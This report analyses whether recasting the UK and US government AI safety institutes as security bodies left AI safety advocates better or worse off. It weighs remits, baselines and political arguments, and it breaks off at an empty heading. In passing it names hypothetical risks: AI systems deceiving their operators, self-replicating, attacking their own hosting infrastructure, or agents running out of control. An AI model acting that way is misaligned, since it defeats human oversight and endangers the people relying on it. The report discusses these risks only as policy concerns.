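# Whether AI safety advocates gained or lost when government AI safety institutes were recast as security bodies

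## What changed at the institutes, and what would count as a gain or a loss

In November 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a small public body whose technical staff would test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) for dangerous abilities. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names. The UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Both governments also gave the institutes new remits and began describing their work in terms of national security, crime and technical standards. This report calls these changes the security reframing.

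AI safety advocates had a lot at stake in these institutes. They are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack, or AI systems that escape human control. People disagree about whether the reframing left these advocates better or worse off, partly because they disagree about what to compare it with.

### Testing without a veto

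The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. It opened on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and three months later it reported having two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of over a hundred technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The US institute was much smaller and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* put it at around a dozen staff and $10 million (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024).

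Neither institute ever had the power to stop a company from releasing a model, so neither lost it when they were recast as security bodies. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions, and will not certify any system as safe. Pre-deployment testing, in which government staff test a model before its developer releases it, depended on voluntary cooperation from the start. The leading companies had pledged to give the UK institute access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with the US institute on evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

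### The British texts

The institute's 2023 remit was wide. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the government planned early tests in four areas. Testers would check whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or build a biological or chemical weapon, and would examine effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy. They would also try to break the models' safeguards and look for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-replication. In its launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

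Some narrowing had begun even then, as the UK government had left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international and domestic processes rather than cover them at the Bletchley summit. The institute still took up some of this work. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it had addressed AI's potential to manipulate public opinion and to reinforce bias in transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these topics.

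Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Its statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" is hard to reconcile with Kyle's statement, in the same release, that the institute's work "won't change".

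Both can be true only if bias had never been much of a concern there. Kyle (2025) more or less took this position ten days later in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as discrimination. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had already said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". These claims are hard to reconcile with the grant calls and with the founding paper, which included effects on society among its four areas for testing. At a minimum, the government withdrew a promise that outsiders could cite when asking the institute to test for bias. We can't tell from press releases how much actual work was dropped along with it.

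In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) said where work on bias would go. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of countering bias, and to the department's work on AI assurance, which concerns responsible adoption of AI across the economy. Neither description includes tests of frontier models by people with early access.

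The press release left out loss of control, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for AI "running amok". Kyle put it back within a fortnight. Both the statement and the letter cite the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious users. In the statement Kyle added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". For safety advocates this is probably the most important passage in the British texts, because it keeps their central worry within the remit of a body now named for security. The institute's first grant fund under the new name partly supports this reading. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offered researchers up to £200,000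 for work that included "oversight and control" of highly capable systems.

The official language has kept changing since. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its stated mission, to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", mentions neither safety nor security. On its website, the institute still describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". In the October 2026 speech, Narayan wanted machines that leave "human beings, in charge".

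### The American text

In 2024, NIST presented a strategy for the US institute based on two principles: that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and that AI safety depends on science. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick, commerce secretary under Donald Trump, instead complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer have to put up with them. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

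Despite this rhetoric, much of the center's structure and work stayed the same. It remained inside NIST, and it would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for capabilities that threaten national security. Its new duties were to compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. The last duty commits a testing body to one side of other countries' arguments about regulation, and the UK texts contain no equivalent.

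Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits loss of control. "Such as" allows for other risks, but "demonstrable" favours harms that testers can already show, and in June 2025 an AI system escaping its makers was still mostly a forecast. Loss of control may now fit that description better. An Associated Press report of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes mounting reports of out-of-control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Still, nothing in Lutnick's statement corresponds to Kyle's passage on risks from the models themselves. The British government explicitly excluded bias and kept loss of control, while the American government mentioned neither.

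### What "security" covers and what it leaves out

Computer scientists tend to distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as a system's avoidance of unintended harm and security as its resilience against deliberate attack. They give the example of a message that either noise on the line or an attacker could corrupt. The two threats need very different defences. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the recipient recomputes it and compares. This is useless against an attacker, who can compute a new checksum to match the altered message. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

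Some failures involve both security and safety. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, a security breach has caused a safety failure. Other failures involve only safety. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a patient follows it, there was no attack, and better security would not have helped.

The governments use the words more loosely. In the 2023 founding paper, UK officials defined AI safety as preventing harms of every kind, "deliberate or accidental", and AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers. The AI Security Institute's 2025 remit matches neither definition. The typical threat it describes is a person who uses AI to attack the public, not one who attacks an AI system. By the government's earlier definitions, most of the work the institute committed to in 2025 is therefore still safety work, despite its new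 name.

Loss of control is harder to classify as a security problem because it need not involve a human attacker, but it can be included by treating the AI system as the adversary. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does this. It sets out an agenda that the security firm Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others drew up from interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society. The agenda includes a project on "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts ranked that project fifth for cost-effectiveness but did not include it in their ten most important priorities, where a strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. So "security" can include the threat from a rogue model, though people who work on security may not turn to that problem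 first.

It applies much less well to harm that involves no adversary, human or artificial. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used the term "structural risk" for harm that arises from how AI changes institutions, markets and incentives, with no single faulty model or attacker to blame. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once or not at all. On one prominent but contested account, this helped to bring on the war, even though the trains ran as designed. A more recent example, which could also be called an accident, is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, so a better vision system would not have helped. Engineers had switched the emergency brake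 off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

The 2023 founding paper's possible research projects included ways to measure the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of bringing AI into society. Those effects have no obvious place in a security remit that lists weapons, hacking and fraud.

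### Who wanted what from the institutes

AI ethics groups are people and organisations mainly concerned with harm from AI in use now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, is a fair example. In 2023 the UK government said that tests of societal impacts would build on the work of several organisations, including this one. The exclusion of bias affected these groups first.

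The concerns of ethics groups and safety advocates overlap. Lin and colleagues count both the threat of human extinction and biased systems as safety problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural risk include job losses, monopolies and the erosion of privacy, which ethics groups often work on, as well as nuclear escalation, which concerns people who worry about catastrophe. Many people care about both kinds of harm, and for them a body that drops work on bias but keeps work on bioweapons is a mixed result, whatever it is for an advocate who cares only about catastrophe.

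What did safety advocates want, given that the institutes could not forbid anything? Four things mattered, and the UK's founding paper promised a version of each:

- Access to frontier models, preferably before release.
- Expert staff, who would know what to look for and could judge a company's own test results.
- Published findings, so that other people could act on a result when the institute could not.
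- Influence on policy, which in 2023 meant informing the rules that governments were expected to write.

These aims can conflict. Araujo and colleagues note the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry has been productive but may affect their impartiality, and an institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. National security makes the conflict worse. UK officials argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. That argument helps an institute get access and staff, but it also gives the institute a standing reason to withhold results. An advocate could therefore gain on two of the four counts and lose on a third through the same decision.

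### Three baselines

A gain or a loss is always relative to something, the baseline, and three baselines are in play.

The recast institutes can be compared with three alternatives. The first is the institutes with their original remits, which lasted until February 2025 in the UK and June 2025 in the US. The second is an institute that a government abolished or severely underfunded. The third is a broad institute that kept its funding and access, and went on testing for bias and social effects as well as for weapons and loss of control.

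Lutnick's instruction to test for "demonstrable risks" under voluntary agreements is a loss compared with the institute as it was, because the list of risks is shorter and omits the long-term dangers that most worry safety advocates. Carvao (2025) read the renaming this way, as a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to speed and competition. The same instruction is a gain compared with abolishing the institute, since federal staff would go on testing frontier models for help with biological and chemical weapons under a president who had just revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Chris MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was closer to this second reading and saw the "core mission under a new name". Carvao and MacKenzie disagree about what would otherwise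 have happened, not about anything in Lutnick's statement.

The fair baseline differs between the two countries. In Washington, abolition was at least thinkable in early 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that February that he had not come "to talk about AI safety". Comparing the surviving center with an underfunded institute may also overstate the difference in funding, because the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets by the Associated Press's estimate. In Britain, the threat of closure is a weaker excuse. Sunak's government had promised annual funding for the rest of the decade, subject to continued need, and the institute already had staff and access to models when Kyle renamed it. The institute before the renaming therefore seems the more natural baseline there.

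A broad institute that survived is the hardest baseline to use, because neither Britain nor the United States tried it after 2025. The closest existing comparison is the European Union's AI Office, which Araujo and colleagues describe as having a much broader and stronger mandate. It regulates the EU's whole AI market, and it also has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, so one body can evidently combine a broad mandate with testing. But the AI Office is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act, while the British and American institutes began without regulatory powers. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence that a broad institute could have lasted in Britain, and even weaker evidence for the United States.

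## The arguments for a gain and for a loss

Advocacy groups, academics and ministers reacted to the 2025 renamings within days or weeks, and few of them said what baseline they were using. Their reactions contain two arguments that safety advocates gained, because the change gave the institutes focus and helped them survive politically. They also contain three arguments that safety advocates lost, because the change split a coalition, neglected harms that have no attacker, and tied the institutes to national rivalry. Hardly anyone assessed the effect on safety advocates in particular. Kyle was defending a decision, and ethics groups were objecting to its effect on their own concerns, so some of the arguments depend on unstated premises.

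### Focus

A small staff can test properly for only a few dangers. Dropping work on bias is a gain for safety advocates only if it frees a useful amount of staff time, that time goes to catastrophic risk, and somebody else takes on bias.

In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) confirmed the point about bias and assigned the subject to other programmes in the technology department. He also justified concentrating on security now by saying that the AI capabilities "most relevant to national security" had shown a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months.

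The Georgetown University academic Mark MacCarthy backed the new British name for a different reason, which was that it matched the work. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that politicians had adopted the term "AI safety" because it was malleable enough to let them work on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation while placating people who feared extinction. Safety advocates have reason to be careful with this ally, because he regards fears of extinction as science fiction and was glad to see governments sideline them.

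MacCarthy also gives the best reply to the claim that others can handle bias. On this view, developers have to deal with bias in the model itself and can't leave it to the businesses that use the model, so any testing institute should check for it. A bank that builds a loan tool on a frontier model can test the tool, but it can do little about bias in the underlying model, and every other firm that uses the model has the same problem.

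Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that the government had any plan for the harms it had dropped from the agency's focus, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a longer statement in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle cited the International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems amplify social and political biases and so cause concrete harm. Kyle also relied on that report.

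The government's own claims of continuity weaken the point about staff time. If Kyle and Hogarth were right, few people were working on bias, so dropping it freed few people. The government also added work through the new criminal misuse team, which would study fraud and child sexual abuse images. These are serious crimes but not catastrophic risks, so the institute could end up with less time for bioweapons.

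Keeping the topics separate may also take a lot of work. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* against sorting problems too neatly into bias and content. Someone trying to break a model's safeguards may not know in advance whether the model will produce a slur or instructions for a nerve agent.

If a narrower focus was a gain, the institute should have run more and deeper tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks after February 2025. The argument fails if that testing did not increase while work on fraud multiplied. It also fails, at least in part, if nobody with early access to frontier models now tests them for bias. An increase in testing would be weaker evidence for the argument than no increase would be against it, because the institute's budget and the models have also changed.

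### Political survival

In Washington, the more urgent question was whether there would be an institute at all. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote in February 2025 that the US institute seemed "effectively done for". This threat is the basis for the argument that a security focus helped the institutes survive. Neither institute had a statute of its own, so each would last only as long as the politicians in power tolerated it. If Republicans objected to work on bias and speech but not to tests for bioweapons, an institute that did only the tests could keep support in both parties.

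Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, came closest to making this case. After the British announcement, Carson said that "the work needs to go on" whatever the institute was called, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. When the US institute was recast in June, Carson credited its continuation to "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". MacKenzie added that NIST had begun its work on evaluating frontier AI under the first Trump administration, and that the president's budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research. A Republican could accept all of these points without defending Joe Biden's actions.

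Some of the history fits this argument. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rename the US institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. So at least one influential Republican wanted to keep the institute but drop "safety" from its name. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, suggested a reason in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), observing that for some people "AI safety" had grown to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue".

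On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was about to adopt that name, and that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later Lutnick announced a name without "safety" in it. The draft supports Carson's view that the work would continue. It also suggests that Trump's officials could still accept the word, and so that the institute may not have needed to drop it to survive.

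Carson's explanation also has a problem. If lawmakers, companies and the public already supported the institute, their support saved it and the reframing did little. The reframing counts as a gain only if support was failing and the narrower remit restored it.

A body can also survive because it has become useful to people other than safety advocates. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, note that OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to turn the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. They read this as a request for speed over scrutiny. Companies and both parties might pay for such a front door even if safety advocates got very little from it. This is probably the strongest reply to the survival argument, because it holds even if the institute survives.

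Sestito had a related fear, that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had social media moderation. When a government publicly says its testers will not work on freedom of speech, it partly concedes that they had been doing so.

The renaming of autumn 2026 complicates the question further. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the "super intelligence" label as part of an effort to change the story around an unpopular technology. Trump himself prefers the term, and a name can be tied to one president even if it avoids every culture-war subject. ABC News reported divided reactions to the center's closer ties with the White House. Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being close to Trump could bring the center prominence and perhaps money.

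Votes from both parties and a steady or growing budget would fit the survival argument. If the center gave up the contested subjects and still had its funding cut, or still had defenders in only one party, that would count heavily against the argument. Britain is a weaker test because its institute was never as likely to be closed.

### Would anyone be fooled by the new label?

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in early 2025 that a new label would achieve nothing by itself. In his account, safety advocates succeeded in 2023 because they were often the first to explain AI to politicians who knew they needed the explanation. By 2025, politicians believed they understood AI, and they could find out with one search which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047, California's bitterly contested AI safety bill.

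Leicht uses the biblical Saul, who became Paul, to argue that renaming safety as security won't win bipartisan support. Paulus, "head of AI security", asks Congress to limit the open release of models and warns about loss of control. People soon notice that he looks a lot like Saulus, the head of AI safety they remember. When they ask what has changed, Paulus can't admit that "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht concludes that "bipartisan fit has to be bought". Advocates had already added secure data centres and tough export controls to their old platform, but this didn't remove its political baggage. They would have to give up something they wanted in 2023, and Leicht saw little discussion of what that would be.

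This is a good objection to a plan for lobbyists, but it works less well against an institute's remit, for reasons given in Leicht's own essay. Paulus chose his new title to win over an audience, whereas Kyle and Lutnick were the audience, and they already knew what the institutes did before renaming them.

Leicht argues that policies can get through "Secret Congress", where both parties quietly pass measures that nobody is fighting about, only if they require little money or political capital. Many of the things safety advocates want require a lot of one or the other. Voluntary tests by a center with $10 million a year require about as little of both as any AI policy does, so by Leicht's reasoning the testing could survive even if the lobbying failed.

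The British government did give something up when it excluded bias from the institute's work. Leicht insists that the agenda must change before the name does, and here both changed at once. But that concession hurt ethics groups. Safety advocates kept both their worry about loss of control and their case for limits on open models, the positions that reveal a Saulus, an advocate who has changed only in name.

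The objection is strong again when an institute has to persuade somebody. A worrying test result matters only if a company or a legislature acts on it. If the result implies that an expensive rule is needed, a sceptical congressman can ask the question that Paulus couldn't answer. Leicht accepted that such questions would fade once a center for AI security had existed for some time, but thought this would take far too long for people who expected powerful AI soon. If lawmakers in 2026 still treat the institutes' findings as old safety advocacy, that would support Leicht's view. The survival of the institutes wouldn't refute the objection, which was never mainly about whether they would last.

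### Coalition

The coalition argument applies if ethics groups and safety advocates had both defended the institutes, each for its own reasons. If losing out in this way leaves ethics groups without a reason to do so, the next government that wants to cut an institute will meet fewer opponents.

That side complained loudly. Birtwistle was "deeply concerned". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the British change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the US digital rights group the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the rebrand felt like "political pandering" in *The Paris AI Summit and the Pivot to AI Security* (Frazier, Reeve Givens and colleagues, 2025). None of them threatened to stop defending the institute, so the claim that they would is an inference, though a natural one.

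Tony Rost, of the Superintelligence Governance Institute, makes a more theoretical version of the argument in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Rost rates six AI governance arrangements against requirements from political theory, such as legitimacy, accountability and the ability of affected people to contest decisions. Rost rates the UK institute's legitimacy as "strained", partly because excluding bias and wider social harm raises the question of whose concerns it serves. Its openness to challenge gets the same rating, partly because the public lost a way to challenge it when civil society's concerns were dropped from its remit. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgments. Some of the strain also predates the renaming, since ministers created the institute without legislation in 2023.

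Both sides claimed public support. Kyle told Onwurah that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", while Birtwistle said that it was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". In the United States, Carvão and colleagues analysed 10,068 public comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They found that 41% of submissions from big technology companies supported faster development with fewer restraints, while close to 94% of civil society respondents concentrated on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. But people who answer a government consultation aren't typical of the public, and the civil society category combines concerns that have to be separated to test the coalition argument. The analysis shows that many people might defend a broad institute, but not how many of them would stop supporting a narrow one.

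Givens also provides the best reason to doubt that they would. In the same conversation, Givens called the US institute's absence from the Paris summit "a real loss" and said that the Trump administration had to keep investing in the institute. Givens argued that companies needed an expert counterpart in government and that federal agencies buying AI needed independent advice. Neither reason concerns bias, so an ethics group can still want those things from an institute that has disappointed it. But Givens was speaking in February 2025, when the US institute still had its old remit, so the remarks don't show whether that support would outlast a change of remit.

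In the essay on relabelling, Leicht also warns safety advocates against seeking quick wins through alliances with, for instance, environmentalists who oppose data centres, because opponents will hold the whole movement responsible for whatever its partners get into law. If alliances with ethics groups carry the same risk, safety advocates partly benefit from losing one.

The coalition argument is wrong if ethics groups still sign letters, give evidence and lobby for the institutes' budgets after the change. If they have gone silent, the size of the loss depends on how much they were doing before. A group's disappointment at losing promised bias testing doesn't prove that it ever fought for the institute.

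### Harm without an attacker

On the day of the British announcement, the Center for AI Policy warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It noted that the institute's list covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator". As people hand more decisions to AI systems, the group argued, those systems could malfunction in water management, electricity grids, financial markets or on the battlefield without anyone intending harm. It compared worrying only about misuse to asking who the pilot of an aeroplane is while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The group didn't object to the new name and was content for American policymakers to copy it, as long as their institute kept working on technical risks inside AI systems as well as on misuse.

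Ten days later, Kyle more or less conceded this in the passage on risks from the models themselves, which mentions critical infrastructure. If the institute acts on that passage, much of the Center for AI Policy's worry goes away.

But most of the group's examples are accidents, in which a particular system goes wrong. Structural risk, where every system may work as intended, is harder to fit in. Lin and colleagues likewise list systemic disruption separately from malicious use and unforeseen failure. Kyle's passage doesn't cover structural risk. So the British government has answered the argument about accidents, at least on paper, but not the one about structural risk.

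Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) suggest in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a security remit does not have to leave such harm out. They distinguish two kinds of securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. Threat-based securitization identifies an adversary and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based securitization looks at conditions that could lead to harm, often without an adversary, and justifies precautions and safety margins. An institute that took the risk-based approach could study how banks or hospitals come to depend on the same few models and still call the work security.

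The researchers looked for language about risk and about threats in 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Passages about risk also mentioned regulation 66 times, against 7 times for passages about threats. Risk came up more often overall, but regulation still appeared about six times per hundred mentions of risk and only about twice per hundred mentions of threat. "Adversary" occurred with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. The sample is small, and the article was first submitted in November 2024, before either institute was renamed. It describes how people talked, not what any institute did. Still, it gives a reason to check whether an institute's language is about enemies or about conditions, rather than judging by the word "security" alone.

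The British list of weapons, hacking, fraud and abuse mostly concerns threats from enemies. Carvão and colleagues suggest another reason such a list appeals to officials, which is that work on the security and operation of AI is "well documented and measurable", though potentially narrow. Diffuse harm is hard to measure, which makes it easy to drop. That difficulty also weakens the argument that dropping it was a loss, because a broad institute might have listed structural risk among its projects for years and found out little. If the AI Security Institute publishes serious work on emotional dependence, labour markets or interacting AI systems, the argument is wrong that its remit excludes diffuse harm, whatever ministers have said. If it publishes none, it will still be unclear whether the old institute would have published any.

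### Security for whom?

One reader answered Leicht's question about Paulus by writing that AI safety is about the harm we might do to others, while AI security is about the harm others might do to us. The reader thought that only the second, strategic question would bring countries to cooperate. Critics of rivalry conclude the opposite. They argue that loss of control or an engineered pandemic would endanger people everywhere, and that a body that protects one country may hide what it learns, test rivals more harshly than domestic companies, and help its own armed forces adopt AI quickly.

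Kyle's promise to protect "our citizens – and those of our allies" has this national character. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, by a cybersecurity practitioner, similarly complains about people who take "AI security" to mean stopping China from stealing American models. That usage changes what is being protected. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same tension in the texts they studied. Technical organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to humanity, which calls for coordinated action, while government bodies put national security first. They write that the two views can coexist, but that competition between states can undermine the coordination a global danger needs.

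The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, made the most detailed version of this case in Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. The paper begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, while a democratic society should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Engineers then have to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system stays below the limit in a particular setting.

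Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have kept this vocabulary but lost the practices that made it work. No public process has set a limit for AI, and developers test general-purpose models for alarming capabilities without a specific use in mind. Aviation authorities, by contrast, check each aircraft design against requirements for that type and would never certify "vehicles" in general. A model that can't help anyone build a bomb may still misidentify targets, yet a military buyer hurrying to stay ahead of China may take the test result as assurance. They call this substitution "safety revisionism" and name the AI Security Institute, alongside a Pentagon task force, as an example of the capability-testing approach.

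Safety advocates can't simply adopt this argument, because they are among its targets. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse "AI safety" organisations of using speculative existential risks and talk of an arms race to push democratic limits aside. By their account, the damage began well before February 2025, and restoring the old institute wouldn't repair it.

Khlaaf (2025) was more measured in AI Now's statement on the British renaming. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would lead it to examine real dangers in military AI, such as cyber vulnerabilities and leaks of sensitive training data. But Khlaaf also feared that superficial checks would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready".

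Leicht, writing from within the AI safety debate, worried about the same trend. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* explains that security language tempts safety advocates because Republicans might refuse to regulate a commercial product but agree to make a strategic one more reliable. But the drawbacks could be serious. Officials can answer outside experts by citing secrets the experts haven't seen, and can make decisions about risk out of public view. Defence contracts and secrecy are hard to undo, and a race between armed forces may leave less time for safety than a race between companies. In March 2025, though, Leicht thought that the United States had barely begun to securitise AI and could still change course. The essay's scale of securitisation runs from the internet to the Manhattan Project, and a renamed testing institute belongs nearer the internet end.

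The best reply is that rivalry needn't produce lax standards. AI Now's own history describes how American regulators and elected representatives set strict limits for nuclear safety during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Another reader, replying to Leicht's essay on relabelling, cited a less encouraging precedent. In the American debate over a nuclear test ban, scientists with moral objections to the bomb found that to influence policy they had to uphold nuclear deterrence, the framework they had wanted to question.

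The timing makes the effect of the reframing hard to isolate. As Givens noted, the US institute sent nobody to the Paris summit in February 2025, almost four months before it was renamed. The same political change may have produced both the rivalry and the renaming. The rivalry argument looks weak if the institutes keep testing models jointly with foreign counterparts and report faults in American models as readily as in Chinese ones, but strong if their findings become public mainly when a foreign company is at fault.

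### Which arguments can be true together

Most of the arguments for a gain and for a loss can be true at the same time. The arguments about focus and structural risk largely describe the same decision. If an institute moves people from studying social effects to studying bioweapons, it may get better at assessing bioweapons and miss other risks, and both arguments would be right. An advocate who thinks catastrophe will most likely come from an attacker or a rogue model should then count the change as a gain, while one who expects it to come from competition and dependence on AI should count it as a loss.

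Both American parties might support the center because it helps the country against China. If so, the rivalry that protects the center would also damage international cooperation, and safety advocates couldn't keep the protection without accepting the damage.

The coalition argument is also compatible with the survival argument, because votes in a legislature and letters from campaigners are different kinds of support. An institute could win over Republicans this year and still lack supporters when a later government looks for savings. The coalition argument is harder to reconcile with the focus argument, which assumes that other bodies handle bias well. If they do, ethics groups have less to resent, so evidence for that assumption is also evidence against a split.

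The two arguments for a gain also conflict, because the number of people the UK institute had working on bias can't make both gains large. If it had hardly worked on bias, renouncing the subject was a way to please politicians without giving up much work, but it freed almost nobody for other work. If many of its staff worked on bias, the change freed a good deal of time, and Kyle was wrong to say that the work wouldn't change.

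## Votes, budgets and leadership: whether political support grew

The survival argument depends on the assumption that Republicans disliked the US institute before 2025 because of its work on bias. If they objected to regulation in general, or to the idea that AI is dangerous, dropping that work would have won much less support from them. The Senate argued over this in the summer of 2024, when Biden was still president.

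### The Senate bill of 2024

On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law. The institute needed a law because it was based on Biden's executive order on AI, which the Republican platform promised to repeal, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology. Three Democrats, three Republicans and an independent sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Todd Young, one of the Republican sponsors, called it "critical to maintaining American leadership in the global race to advance AI". Competition with other countries was evidently a selling point for the institute well before it was renamed.

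Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the bill. Just before the session, Axios (2024) reported that he had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the whole bill. Several of his attempts to weaken Biden's order failed. One amendment that passed targeted AI ethics by requiring the president to forbid federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments", which check whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

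Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, wrote that the amendment destroyed the bill and gutted Biden's order, according to IT Brew (2024). The Democrats who ran the committee let it through. Their spokesperson said the chair had accepted it to avoid giving Cruz a platform and holding up the committee, and expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later.

So Democrats were already willing to give up language on bias, at least for the time being, to get a bill that would keep the institute alive. They made this trade, roughly the one recommended in the survival argument, more than six months before the British government dropped bias from its own institute's work. The bill cleared the committee but went no further than the Senate, so it did not become law.

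It is hard to say how many Republicans agreed with Cruz, because the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) recorded a voice vote on the bill, with no tally. It did record a tally for the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to computing power and data. That bill passed by 19 votes to 7, but it has little to do with either bias or catastrophe. The seven senators who opposed it may have disliked new federal AI programmes in general, in which case they would not have supported a testing institute just because it stopped testing for bias.

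### What Cruz objected to

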